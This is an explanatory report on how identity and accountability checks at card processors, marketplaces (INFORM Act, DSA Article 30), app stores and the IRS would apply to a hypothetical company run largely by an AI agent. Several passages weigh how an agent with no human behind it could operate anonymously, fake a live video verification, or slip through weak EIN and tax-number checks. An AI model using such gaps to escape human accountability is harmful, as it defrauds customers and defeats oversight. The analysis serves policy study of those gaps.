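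Mastercard will also start monitoring the individual businesses that sell through a payment facilitator, as Checkout.com's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program (GMAP)* (2026) confirms. This will make it harder for a bad seller to go unnoticed among the facilitator's honest ones.

Since October 2026, Visa has also checked new merchants in the Asia-Pacific region for signs of risk before they make enough sales to fall under the usual programmes. It considers fraud, disputes and declined payments together and doesn't publish its thresholds. If Visa confirms that a merchant is risky, issuers may be able to file fraud disputes after the normal deadline, and Stripe may have to close the merchant's account.

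These changes matter for AI agents because a business an agent set up would probably be small and new. The new rules make it harder to collect money from many customers, deliver nothing and disappear before the disputes arrive, but none of them requires a human to run the business.

### Disputes outside the card system

If the customer pays through PayPal or Klarna, that company decides the dispute instead of a card issuer, and the customer typically has up to 180 days to complain. Merchants can respond to Klarna disputes through software. A customer who buys on a marketplace such as Amazon or eBay can claim under its buyer guarantee. The marketplace decides the claim and can take the refund from the seller's balance.

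Sometimes the merchant makes the complaint. Stripe's *Best practices for appealing credit payments restrictions* tells merchants to explain their return policy and how customers agree to it. A merchant with less than six months on Stripe also has to say whether it used another processor before and, if so, supply that processor's last 12 months of statements. An agent could easily fill in the form, but a new business would have no processing history to show.

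A merchant can also bring a legal claim over money that Stripe has frozen. According to Terms.Law's *Demand Letter + AAA Arbitration Generator*, Stripe's terms require 30 days' notice before arbitration. The site, which a lawyer runs, produces both the notice and the arbitration demand from an online form, but someone still has to pay the filing fee.

An unhappy customer might instead complain to a consumer agency. The FTC collects complaints but doesn't resolve individual cases, while a state attorney general's office will often forward a complaint to the company and ask for a response. An agent could draft a good response and prepare the papers for a small claims case, but the company may need a human to appear for it in court.

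Software can handle most of the work in all these disputes, but bearing the loss requires either money or a person who can be reached. Card disputes run smoothly without a human at the company because Stripe already holds some of the company's money. An uncontested $20 dispute costs the company $35 including the fee, so the $1,500 reserve from the earlier example would cover 42 of them.

Once that money runs out, the identity checks at sign-up make it possible to pursue an owner who committed fraud or agreed to pay personally, though they don't make the owner liable for every debt.

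A customer who wins in small claims court still has to collect the judgment, because the court holds none of the company's money. If the agent has already spent all of that money, the customer will probably get nothing unless they can find the owner and show that the owner is personally at fault.

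## The trader: seller verification on online marketplaces

Notebook LLC sells notebooks through a marketplace, where the law gives dissatisfied buyers some help in finding out who the seller is. In the United States and the European Union, marketplaces have to collect identifying details from many of their sellers and show some of those details to buyers. A seller who doesn't cooperate loses the right to sell there.

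### Which sellers the US law covers

Congress passed the INFORM Consumers Act to deter the online sale of stolen, counterfeit and unsafe goods, and it took effect in June 2023. It applies to *high-volume third party sellers*, defined in the text published by GovInfo as sellers who made at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer products and took in at least $5,000 on one marketplace in any continuous 12 months of the past 24.

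A seller has to meet both conditions. Somebody who sells 199 new watches at $1,000 each is not covered, and neither is somebody who sells 1,000 stickers at $2 each. The marketplace counts only sales whose payments it processed, so a business that spreads small sales across several marketplaces may never be covered. "Consumer products" are physical goods, so the company's software licences wouldn't count even if it sold them on a marketplace. The Act also exempts firms that supply the marketplace itself under contract, as long as they publish their contact details and the marketplace has verified them.

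The notebook company qualifies in about the eleventh week. The marketplace then has 20 days to collect and verify the company's details, and in that time the company sells about 55 more notebooks. It could therefore take in almost $6,400 before the Act requires the marketplace to have checked who it is.

A seller who ignored the request would have about as long before suspension. The marketplace must send a notice, wait ten days and then suspend the seller's future sales until the seller provides the details. The Act doesn't require the marketplace to withhold money the seller has already earned, although the marketplace's own terms might.

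### When a company has to name a human

The marketplace must collect the seller's bank account number, tax number, and working email address and phone number. A seller without a bank account can instead give the name of whoever receives the payments. An individual seller must also give their name.

A company can supply either a copy of a government-issued ID for someone acting on its behalf, or a government record or tax document that shows its business name and physical address. Notebook LLC could supply a record or tax document and use its own tax number and bank account, so the Act never requires it to name a human. Like Stripe, the marketplace would in effect rely on what the owner has already told the IRS and the bank.

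The Act sets a demanding standard for verification. The marketplace's methods must let it "reliably determine" that the details are valid, that they belong to the seller or somebody acting for it, and that nobody has stolen or falsified them. But the Act doesn't say what those methods should be. The FTC can write rules on this, and before the first enforcement case, Senators Durbin and Cassidy complained in *Letter to FTC Chair re INFORM Consumers Act* that it had not done so.

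If a seller supplies a valid government-issued tax document, the Act also lets the marketplace presume that the information in it was correct on the date of issue. This saves time with honest sellers, but a genuine document doesn't show that the person uploading it is connected to the company.

At least once a year, the marketplace must remind the seller to keep its details current, and the seller has ten days to certify electronically that it has reported any changes. No named officer has to sign, so an AI agent with access to the account could submit the certification for the owner.

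The required details don't include who owns the company. Suppose the owner sells Notebook LLC to a stranger who keeps its bank account, address, email and phone number. If the company originally supplied a business document rather than a person's ID, the new owner could truthfully certify that the required details had not changed.

### What American buyers see

Once a high-volume seller reaches $20,000 in annual revenue on a marketplace, buyers must be able to see its name, physical address and contact details. The notebook company reaches that threshold in October, so in its first year only the buyers of the last 200 notebooks would benefit from the disclosure.

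The marketplace can put these details about the seller on the product page, or it can wait until the buyer has paid and give them in the order confirmation and the buyer's account history. If a different seller shipped the goods, the marketplace must disclose that too, and identify the other seller if the buyer asks.

The name can be the one the seller uses on the marketplace, and the contact method can be the marketplace's messaging system. A seller who works from home can ask the marketplace to show only their country and state. If the notebook owner did this, a buyer might see a shop name, a state and a message box. That would satisfy the Act, but a buyer who wanted to sue would need to get the rest of the seller's details from the marketplace.

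Home sellers can lose this privacy if they lied to get it or don't answer customers within a reasonable time. The marketplace must then give them notice and suspend them unless they agree to full disclosure. An agent that answered every message promptly would help keep the owner's address private.

### Article 30 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's equivalent is Article 30 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms. The article covers every business that sells goods or services to EU consumers through a marketplace, whatever its sales, and calls these businesses *traders*. Because it includes services, it also applies to app stores. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article in full.

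Before a trader can sell anything, the marketplace must obtain the trader's name, address, phone number and email address, a copy of their identification document or an electronic ID, and their payment account details. If the trader is listed in a public trade register, the marketplace also needs the register's name and the trader's number in it. The trader must also certify that they will offer only products and services that comply with EU law. For traders who were already selling on 17 February 2024, marketplaces had 12 months to try to get this information and then had to suspend those who hadn't supplied it.

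It isn't clear whether a company has to provide a person's ID. Article 30 requires marketplaces to obtain "the identification document of the trader", but only "where applicable to the trader", and a company has no passport. The DSA's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list company certificates and trade register certificates among the documents a marketplace can request. A cautious marketplace would probably ask for a representative's passport anyway.

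The marketplace must make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete. It can use free official databases run by the EU or a member state, or ask the trader for supporting documents. Under the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, marketplaces need not carry out "excessive or costly online fact-finding exercises" and do not guarantee the information to consumers. The trader is liable for its accuracy.

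A marketplace can look up a German company in a national register, but an EU database is unlikely to contain much information about a Delaware LLC. The marketplace would have to rely mainly on documents supplied by Notebook LLC itself. Even a certificate from Delaware would show only that the company exists.

If the marketplace has reason to believe that a trader's details are wrong or out of date, it must ask the trader to correct them and suspend the trader's sales to EU consumers if the trader doesn't. A trader who is refused or suspended can complain, and the marketplace must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. The DSA therefore requires human involvement at the marketplace, but it is unclear whether a corporate seller must also provide a human.

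Article 29 of the *Digital Services Act* exempts marketplaces run by micro and small enterprises from its seller verification rules. In EU law, a small enterprise generally has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The exemption depends on the size of the marketplace, so a tiny shop on a large marketplace still has to comply.

| | INFORM Consumers Act | DSA, Article 30 |
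|---|---|---|
| Sellers covered | High-volume sellers of new or unused physical goods | All traders selling goods or services to EU consumers |
| Deadline for details | Ten days after the seller qualifies | Before the trader can sell |
| Identity of a company | A representative's ID, or an official document with the company's name and address | The trader's identification document or electronic ID, where applicable |
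| Contact details | Email address and phone number | Name, address, email address and phone number |
| Payment details | Bank account number or payee's name | Payment account details |
| Tax number | Yes | No |
| Trade register number | No | Yes, if the trader has one |
| Promise to sell only lawful products | No | Yes |
| Standard of checking | Methods that "reliably determine" the details are genuine, within ten days | "Best efforts", before the trader can sell |
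| Updates | Seller certifies at least once a year | Marketplace acts if it has reason to doubt the details |
| Shown to buyers | Name, address and contact details, from $20,000 a year | Name, address, contact details, register number and the promise, from the first sale |
| Small marketplaces | Covered | Exempt |

The European law is stricter about timing, because a fraudulent seller can do a lot of damage in eleven weeks. The American law sets a higher standard for the check itself, at least in its wording. It also requires a tax number, which leads back to a human at the IRS. (Separate tax rules make marketplaces report what their sellers earn.)

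### Amazon's documents and video calls

Both laws set minimums, and the FTC calls the INFORM Act "a floor, not a ceiling". A marketplace has reason to ask sellers for more, since it may have to refund buyers whom a seller cheats.

Amazon's *Registration guide* lists three kinds of document that prospective Amazon.com sellers should have ready: a government-issued ID or passport, a recent bank or credit card statement, and business registration documents. Under the INFORM Act, a company could provide either the government-issued identification or the business registration documents, and would need neither until it had made 200 sales. After one successful registration, a seller can open accounts in Amazon's stores worldwide.

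Amazon may also ask for a live video call. Sarah_Amzn's *How to Prepare for Your Video Verification Call*, a staff post on Amazon's Indian seller forum, explains that the applicant needs a device with a front-facing camera and a microphone, and that an Amazon representative will ask to see both sides of their documents. Verification can take up to three working days. According to Levi_Dylan_Amazon's *Tips to Prepare for Your Identity Verification Video Call*, Amazon can ask for a call "at different times during your selling journey", not only at sign-up, and reviewers may want more information afterwards.

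The owner has to take the video call personally, which is unusual among the steps in this business. The owner's agent could collect the documents, fill in the application and book the appointment. An agent with no human behind it would have to fake a face and documents on live video while a person watched and asked it to turn the documents over. AI-generated video is now good enough that this can't be ruled out, but it is still riskier than uploading a forged scan, which an applicant can take time to prepare.

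A nominee would have far less trouble, because the posts describe a check of documents and identity, with no questions about how the business works. But the nominee would still have to be available and willing if there were a second call a year later.

Honest sellers sometimes fail verification. In Amazon Seller Forums' *Video Identity Verfication*, a seller says they showed original, valid documents on a call and learned two days later that Amazon couldn't verify them and would disable the account. When they asked what had gone wrong, they got no specific answer. This is one side of one dispute, and it doesn't show how often Amazon makes such mistakes. But a private marketplace can reject a seller without giving a detailed reason, and a small business that depends on Amazon may have no comparable place to sell.

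Amazon also has more freedom with information it collects for its own purposes. If a marketplace collects data solely to comply with the INFORM Act, it can't use that data for anything else unless another law requires it.

### Enforcement against Temu and AliExpress

The first INFORM case came more than two years after the Act took effect. The FTC's complaint against Whaleco, which operates the marketplace Temu, was filed on 5 September 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement*. Temu had already agreed to settle for $2 million. ArentFox Schiff's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement Action Results in $2 Million Penalty* reports that the court entered the order three days after the filing, and that the FTC had sent Temu a letter explaining the Act before it took effect.

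The case was about what Temu showed its customers. The FTC alleged that Temu at first gave them no way to report suspicious activity by phone, then added one that was hard to use. Until November 2024, Temu also had no reporting tool on the products it displayed inside games, where shoppers spin wheels and earn coupons. The Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction for Alleged Violations* (2025) adds that Temu failed to sufficiently disclose some sellers' details, such as their addresses. In their announcements, neither agency accused Temu of failing to verify its sellers' identities.

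The $2 million penalty was small. *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case* gives the maximum as $53,088 per violation, so a court could have imposed that much for about 38 violations. State attorneys general can seek the same penalties.

European fines have been much larger but concern a different part of the DSA. Marketplaces and other platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal products, and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online retail and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan to fix this.

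In July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million. JURIST's *European Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the fine as one of the largest under the Digital Services Act so far. The Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that AliExpress failed to properly assess the risks of illegal products or take effective measures against them. AliExpress, which has nearly 200 million users in the EU, plans to appeal, according to DW. It reportedly considers the fine disproportionate and says the Commission ignored improvements the company had already made.

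The European Commission's case against AliExpress over trader identity ended without a fine. The Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against AliExpress under Digital Services Act* (2024) lists Article 30, on trader traceability, among the provisions that AliExpress might have breached. AliExpress settled that part of the case in June 2025 by making commitments. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* shows that the settlement covered trader traceability, while the risk findings went on towards the fine.

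AliExpress must use technology to verify sellers' identities more robustly and make their details directly accessible from each product page, under commitments that the European Commission made binding for five years (*Commission makes AliExpress' commitments under the Digital Services Act binding*, 2025). Breaking a commitment would automatically breach the Digital Services Act. An independent trustee must report to the Commission on AliExpress's progress in November 2025 and after the first and second years.

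The Commission has also asked Shein, another large online retailer, about the traceability of its traders, according to the European Parliament's *Aliexpress, Temu, Shein in the Spotlight*. National regulators also enforce Article 30 of the Digital Services Act. In Ireland, the CCPC's *The Digital Services Act* explains that the consumer regulator is responsible for Articles 30 to 32.

### Whether sellers are who they claim to be

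None of these cases measured how many sellers had given false identities. The Temu settlement in the United States concerned whether buyers could see sellers' details and report problems. A marketplace could prominently display every seller's address even if some were invented.

The AliExpress commitments come closest to showing that a marketplace's trader checks were inadequate. The Commission was concerned enough about traceability to investigate, and AliExpress's promise of "more robust" checks suggests that its existing ones had weaknesses. But the settlement includes neither a finding that AliExpress broke Article 30 nor an estimate of how many of its traders were untraceable.

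The Commission used test purchases against Temu. An independent organisation bought products and found that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, while many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could come off and choke a child. These results are good evidence about the products but little evidence about the sellers, because a charger can be safe or dangerous whether its seller is a company with a verified director and a real address or someone using a stolen identity.

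To test whether sellers are who they claim to be, investigators could take a random sample, look up each seller's registration number, call the phone number and send a letter to the address. They could also ask the people named whether they had heard of the shop, which would reveal stolen identities that a register search would miss. Nominees would be harder to detect because they would know what to say.

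The DSA already requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits of their compliance with its obligations, including Article 30. AliExpress's trustee should also be able to examine how well the company's new identity checks work. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a marketplace holds a document for every trader, but confirming that each trader is the person in the document takes more work, and the "best efforts" standard doesn't require the marketplace to have done so.

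Identifying a seller doesn't guarantee that anyone will act against them. Before the Temu case, Durbin and Cassidy found no sign that prosecutors had brought a case against any seller identified through the INFORM Act's reporting tools. The law firm Lewis Silkin says AliExpress enforced its own penalties so poorly that stores selling illegal products stayed open. Better identity checks wouldn't have closed those stores, because AliExpress already knew which ones they were. Dishonest traders also got around its product checks by listing goods in the wrong category, where the requirements were looser.

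## The developer: identity checks at Apple and Google

The notebook company also publishes a phone app, and Apple and Google both check who is behind an app before customers can download it from their stores. Google is now extending its check to Android apps that people get elsewhere, including from a developer's own website.

### What each company asks for

Apple's *Program enrollment* requires an individual to be an adult and to publish under their legal name, which buyers see as the seller. A company publishes under its own name and must be a legal entity with a working website and a *D-U-N-S number*, a nine-digit business identifier from the data company Dun & Bradstreet. The person who enrols the company must have the authority to bind it to contracts. An employee, unlike an owner, must also give a reference who can confirm that authority.

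Apple tells a "single-person business" to enrol as an individual but doesn't say whether that includes an LLC with one owner. Notebook LLC is a legal entity, so its owner could probably enrol it as an organisation.

Google's *Required information to create an Android Developer Console account* covers developers who publish only outside Google Play, Google's own store. They give a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and confirm the email address and phone number with one-time codes. An individual can publish under a different name. Google's *Required information to create a Play Console developer account* lists similar details for developers who use the store.

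| | Apple, individual | Apple, organisation | Google, individual | Google, organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Their own | The company's | Their own | The company's |
| Identity document | Photo ID, in some cases | Photo ID of the person enrolling, in some cases | Government ID, in some cases | Government ID, in some cases |
| D-U-N-S number | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Website | No | Yes | No | Yes |
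| Fee | $99 a year | $99 a year | $25 outside Google Play | $25 outside Google Play |

An AI agent could do much of this for the owner, including building the website, paying the fee and requesting the D-U-N-S number, which can take up to 28 days according to Google's *Understanding Android developer verification*. Only a human can supply a genuine photo ID or selfie, or be the person with authority to bind the company, so enrolling as a company still requires a human.

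Apple's identity checks are harder than most for one person to pass for several accounts. Anyone who enrols through Apple's developer app must photograph their ID and use the same device throughout. Apple then links the verified identity to one Apple Account and won't verify it again for another. A nominee could therefore lend their name to only one account this way.

Apple also looks at how the applicant uses their device. It says the device may use how often it is in motion, roughly how many calls its owner makes each week and their Maps history to calculate a fraud score, which it then sends to Apple. Apple doesn't say how much the score counts, but a phone bought for an agent and left on a shelf would presumably look odd, even if the passport was real.

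Apple and Google may repeat some identity checks after a developer enrolls. Apple may ask for identification when a membership renews or when someone takes over as the account's legal representative. Google Play developers must update their legal name or address if it changes, and Google may remove their apps if it can't verify the new details.

### Public details in Europe

The Digital Services Act's rules on traders apply to both stores. Apple's *Manage European Union Digital Services Act trader requirements* explains that developers decide for themselves whether they are traders. Charging for an app or showing ads in it suggests that they are, while a hobbyist with no commercial plans may not be.

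Traders on Apple's App Store confirm their email address and phone number with codes and upload a document showing their business name and address. Apple then shows their contact details, including the address, to customers in all 27 EU countries. Apple began refusing updates from developers without trader details in October 2024 and said it would remove their apps from the EU store from 17 February 2025, according to MacRumors' *Developers Now Required to Share Phone Number and Address* (2024).

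An individual can display a P.O. box, but for an organisation, Apple automatically fills in the address attached to the organisation's D-U-N-S number. If Notebook LLC gave Dun & Bradstreet the owner's home address, European customers could see it.

### How Android ties an app to a developer

Until recently, an Android developer could avoid Google's identity check by *sideloading*, which means distributing an app outside the official store for people to install themselves. Google announced in August 2025 that it would close most of this gap. The new system works like this:

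1. The developer verifies their identity with Google.
2. They register the app's *package name*, a unique identifier such as "com.notebookllc.planner".
3. They prove that the app is theirs. Every Android app carries a digital signature made with a private key, a secret that the developer keeps. As TechRepublic's *Google Confirms Timeline for Android Developer Verification* (2026) describes, the developer uploads a copy of the app signed with this key, and Google links the package name to their account.
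4. Google installs a background service called Android Developer Verifier on customers' phones.
5. When somebody tries to install the app, the service checks whether it belongs to a verified developer. If it does, the installation goes ahead as usual.

A criminal could copy the planner app and add malware, but they couldn't sign the copy as the owner without the owner's key. They would have to register it under another name or persuade customers to install an unregistered app.

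Google registers most Google Play apps automatically. It compares developer verification to an airport ID check, which confirms who a traveller is without searching their bags. A verified developer can still publish a harmful app.

The phone blocks the normal installation of an unregistered app, but developers and experienced users can install it from a computer with a tool called Android Debug Bridge. Users can also go through what Google calls the "advanced flow". As Keverenge (2026) explains in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, the user turns on a setting, authenticates, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

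The one-day wait is meant to defeat scammers who pressure people into installing something immediately. It gives the victim time to hang up and ask somebody.

Google also offers free accounts for students and hobbyists, which require only an email address. These accounts can share any number of apps, but with only 50 devices, up from 20 originally. An AI agent could probably open one without a human, but 50 devices is too few for most businesses or scams.

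### The first two months

The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google chose these countries because fraudulent apps had hit them particularly hard, 9to5Google reported. In *Android developer verification* (2026), Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, listed the seven stores covered first: Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and the stores of Honor, Oppo, Transsion, vivo and Xiaomi.

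This start was narrower than Google had planned. Under its earlier guidance, the rule would have covered any app installed on a certified (Google-approved) device in those countries. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) now includes a note, dated the day before the launch, that the protections would begin with participating stores.

An Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026) suggests that the launch went smoothly. In *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that developers have registered millions of apps, which account for more than 99% of Android installs worldwide. Google will extend the check to every country from January 2027, starting with the same seven distributors and reaching every source of apps over several months.

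The 99% figure counts installs, so a few very popular apps affect it more than thousands of obscure ones. It also measures registration, not whether fewer people are losing money to scams. The first phase could provide little evidence about scam losses because it concentrated on established stores, while Google's main argument for the system concerns apps from everywhere else.

### The dispute over anonymous apps

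Google says that when it takes down a harmful app, the same people quickly release another under a new identity. Requiring a verified identity would make this harder, because they would need a new person as well as a new app each time. Google's analysis found more than 90 times as much malware from sideloaded sources as on Google Play.

That is a large difference, but it doesn't show how much identity checks help. Google can also vet and remove apps on Google Play, which could mostly explain the lower rate of malware there. Google also has a commercial interest, since sideloading competes with its store.

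Open-source developers have led the opposition. F-Droid, an app store for free and open-source software, calls the plan an "existential" threat, according to *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, published by Keep Android Open, a campaign site against the rules. Many of the thousands of apps F-Droid carries could become harder to install if their developers don't register. F-Droid is still developing its own app, and *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes a complete rewrite.

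The developers of NewPipe, which plays YouTube videos without ads, refuse to register. They have begun telling users how to get around the new restrictions, as Mehta (2026) reports in *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown*.

The critics make several arguments:

- **Security:** Google already scans Android phones for malware without knowing who wrote it, and criminals can register too. This is true, and a criminal could also use an account that somebody else had verified. But each new identity costs money or effort, so the check could reduce repeat offences without preventing first ones.
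- **Privacy:** A developer who makes tools for dissidents may not be able to name themselves safely. Google replies that its process for handling government requests for data won't change. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a developer who avoided Google Play may previously have had no identity file at Google for a government to request.
- **Control:** The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sees control over which apps people can install as a route to censorship. Google says that sideloading is "not going anywhere" and that verified developers can distribute their apps wherever they like.
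- **Friction:** Keep Android Open counts nine steps in the advanced flow and expects almost nobody to finish them. It adds that the flow runs through Google's own services, so Google could tighten or remove it without updating Android itself.

The campaign overstates its case in saying there is "no opt-out", since the advanced flow is one. But the flow, with its 24-hour wait to protect scam victims, will probably also put off many people who want to install a harmless app. In an Android Authority poll, 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open, though readers of an Android news site probably care about this more than most phone owners do.

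The privacy argument seems the strongest, because neither extra time nor a lower fee would help a developer who can't safely give their name.

### The open web

A phone's browser will load almost any website without Apple or Google checking who wrote it. Notebook LLC could therefore turn its planner into a *web app*, a site that works much like an installed app, and publish it without enrolling anywhere as a developer.

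The owner's web host and card processor would still ask who their customer is, but not who wrote the software. The company would also lose its app store listings and access to some of the phone's features.

Web pages' limited access to a customer's phone is a fair reason to treat them differently from installed apps. An installed app can ask for permission to read text messages, including the codes that banks send, while a web page generally can't. An agent with no human behind it could publish much more easily on the web, but its pages could do less on a customer's phone than an app could.

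### When an agent writes and submits every update

Suppose the owner enrols properly, then gives an AI agent the signing key and access to both developer accounts. The agent writes and submits every update, and the owner never looks at the code.

Under Apple's Developer Program License Agreement, "Authorized Developers" are a company's employees, contractors and members, each of whom needs their own developer account. An agent is none of these. If Apple regarded it as a developer in its own right, the owner could be breaking the agreement by letting it work on the app.

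It seems more natural to treat the agent as a tool, like the other software developers use to build apps. The agreement covers applications "developed by You", where "You" means whoever accepted the agreement. Similarly, Apple lets outside contractors help with a submission, but the organisation selling the app must submit it. An agent working through the company's account would be submitting as the company.

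The agreement therefore holds the account's owner responsible for what the agent does. If an update secretly copied customers' contacts, Notebook LLC would be in breach if it had enrolled as an organisation, but the owner would be personally in breach if they had enrolled as an individual. An owner who plans to leave everything to an agent has a good reason to enrol the company, although this wouldn't protect them from claims over their own wrongdoing.

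Many owners probably don't know what they have accepted. *"One more thing…" and 76,000 Words*, by the British law firm Freeths, counts 133 defined terms in Apple's agreement. Owners can accept the agreement with one click, but reading it at 250 words a minute would take about five hours.

Google lets developers register package names automatically from the systems that build and release their apps, or have an app store do it for them. The phone checks whether an app belongs to a verified developer, regardless of who wrote it, so every update that the agent signed with the owner's key would pass. If an update turned out to be harmful, Google would know whose account it came from, but customers might already have installed it.

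## The responsible party: tax numbers and income reports

Notebook LLC's bank, card processor and marketplace all ask for a tax number and, to some extent, treat it as a link to a real person. The link is weaker than it looks because the IRS can issue a number within minutes and with little checking.

### Applying for a tax number

An *employer identification number* (EIN) is a nine-digit number that a business uses on tax returns and other tax documents. A business doesn't need employees to get one. The IRS's *21.7.13 Assigning Employer Identification Numbers (EINs)* (2026), a manual for the staff who issue the numbers, notes that some organisations request one only to open a bank account or satisfy state or local law. Its examples include bowling leagues and companies that the IRS treats as part of their owner. The IRS treats Notebook LLC this way, so the company may need an EIN mainly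 for its bank.

The owner can apply for a tax number online by answering questions about the company and entering their own details as responsible party. If the details pass some automatic checks, the number appears at the end of the session, and the company can use it immediately to file a return or pay tax. An application takes about four business days by fax and four weeks by post.

Since 13 May 2019, the responsible party has had to be an individual, except for government bodies (Nossaman, *EIN Kleine Komplikation*, 2019). Before then, Notebook LLC could have named Holding LLC as its responsible party. Nossaman, a law firm, says the IRS wanted to prevent fraud and reduce the number of "zombie entities".

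### What the IRS checks and what it takes on trust

| Detail | What the IRS does before issuing a number |
|---|---|
| Responsible party's name and tax number | Checks that they match its records |
| Whether the responsible party is alive | Looks for a recorded death, for certain kinds of entity |
| Company's name | Looks for a business with the same name in the same state |
| Whether the company legally exists | Usually takes the applicant's word |
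| Whether the responsible party controls the company | Takes the applicant's word |

The manual tells staff not to refuse a number solely because the applicant hasn't yet registered the company with a state. They ask for registration papers only if they have a specific reason, such as a possible duplicate. Since 2000, applicants have had to sign the form only if they want somebody else to receive the number, and that signature must be handwritten.

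An EIN therefore shows only that somebody knew a person's name and matching tax number, not that this person applied for it, runs the company or has even heard of the company. Social security numbers leak often enough that knowing one is weak evidence of being its owner.

Staff can refer a suspicious application to investigators as a lead, but the instructions for doing so require them to note the EIN they assigned, so the applicant may already have the number. Applications from one person for many companies are not suspicious in themselves, and the limit of one number per business day still allows about 250 a year.

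The name on file is more useful after something has gone wrong. If Notebook LLC defrauded its customers, investigators could start with the responsible party, who would have to explain either what the company did or how a stranger came to use their tax number.

### Owners without an American tax number

Some foreign owners have no social security number and can't get the IRS's substitute, an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN). The IRS tells them to write "foreign" or "N/A" in the box for the responsible party's number. They can't use the online form, so they have to apply by fax, by post or, if the business is based abroad, by telephone.

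The IRS then has no record to compare with the name. Under IRS guidance to its telephone staff, a caller without a US tax number can still receive the EIN if their position in the company entitles them to it. The application must still name a human, but the IRS has little means of telling whether that person exists. Its check is weakest for the owners whom American courts would find hardest to reach, which leaves more of the checking to the bank.

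### What marketplaces and card processors report

Each year, marketplaces and card processors report a seller's total receipts to the IRS on Form 1099-K and send the seller a copy. The IRS can then compare the total with the seller's tax return.

A marketplace has to report a seller only if it handled more than 200 sales for them *and* paid them more than $20,000 in the year. Congress replaced this test with a $600 threshold in 2021, but the IRS never fully enforced the new threshold, and Congress restored the old test in July 2025. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 1099-K* (2026), revised for December, still includes the restored test. Some states have lower thresholds.

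Notebook LLC passes the federal test with its 801st notebook, in October. The marketplace then reports the whole year's sales, which come to $25,000.

The IRS (2025) says card payments have no reporting minimum. But according to Stripe's *1099-K tax forms*, Stripe applies the marketplace test and issues the federal form only to accounts with more than $20,000 and 200 transactions. Stripe may consider itself a payment network covered by that test. The difference could matter to a shop that sells 100 licences a year, but not to Notebook LLC, whose 1,500 licences bring in $30,000. Stripe also combines accounts that share a tax number, so opening a second account wouldn't keep a company below the threshold.

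Both forms show gross receipts, before fees and refunds. The owner reports the full $55,000 and then deducts the company's costs. American businesses use Form W-9 to give their tax details to whoever pays them. Because the IRS taxes Notebook LLC's profit as the owner's, the owner is supposed to enter their own number on the form instead of the LLC's. The income reports can therefore lead straight to a human, even though the company has its own EIN.

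### Missing and incorrect numbers

A seller who gives no valid tax number can face *backup withholding*, which requires the payer to send 24% of each payment to the IRS (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2025). KPMG's *Final regulations* (2026) dates the current rules for marketplaces and payment apps to 7 August, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that they match the version the IRS proposed in January.

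Under that proposal, the IRS's *Backup Withholding on Third Party Network Transactions* (2026), withholding starts with the sale that takes the seller past both thresholds. Suppose the marketplace let Notebook LLC trade without a tax number:

- **First year:** the marketplace would withhold nothing from the first 800 notebooks. The last 200 bring in $5,000, and it would withhold $1,200 of that.
- **Second year:** it would withhold from the first notebook onwards, because it had made reportable payments the year before. On the same sales, this would come to $6,000.

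Withholding would continue each year, no matter how little the company sold, until the company supplied a tax number or went a full year without being paid through the marketplace.

An honest owner can count the withheld 24% towards their tax bill. An AI agent with no human behind it couldn't safely claim that money back, but it would keep the other 76%, so withholding alone wouldn't prevent it from operating anonymously.

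The marketplace would probably act first. The INFORM Act requires it to suspend a high-volume seller who doesn't supply a tax number, and some marketplaces are stricter. Etsy suspends shops that pass $500 in sales without giving taxpayer details, according to TaxAct's *How to Report Income to the IRS as an Etsy Seller*. Notebook LLC would pass $500 in sales in its second week.

A false tax number can go unnoticed for longer than a missing one. Payers can check that a name and number match before they file, using an IRS service described in the agency's *Reporting requirements*. If they don't, they may have to wait for the IRS to notice a mismatch. TAB Service, which sells tax-form software and services, told payers who filed forms in January or February 2026 to expect mismatch notices in October. Those forms covered 2025, so a seller who gave a false number in January 2025 could have traded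 for 21 months before the marketplace heard about it. The marketplace would then ask for the right details and start withholding if it didn't get them.

Comparing income with tax returns is also slow. The marketplace has until 31 March to file its income report electronically, and the owner's return is normally due in April. The IRS then matches the two and writes to anybody whose figures don't agree, which often takes until the following year. A fraudulent shop that opened in January and closed in June could be gone for nine months before the IRS received the first report of its sales.

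### If the notebook shop were Irish

If the owner instead formed an Irish company that sold the same number of notebooks at €25 each, the marketplace would have to follow DAC7, a 2021 EU directive that has applied to online platforms since 2023.

DAC7 requires a platform to collect a company's name, address, tax number and business registration number, and its VAT number if it has one. An individual seller must also give their date of birth. The platform checks these details against its own records and any free official database of tax numbers. By 31 January it reports what the seller earned in each quarter of the previous year, how many sales they made and what fees the platform took. If the platform reports to another EU country, that country's tax authority passes the information on to Ireland.

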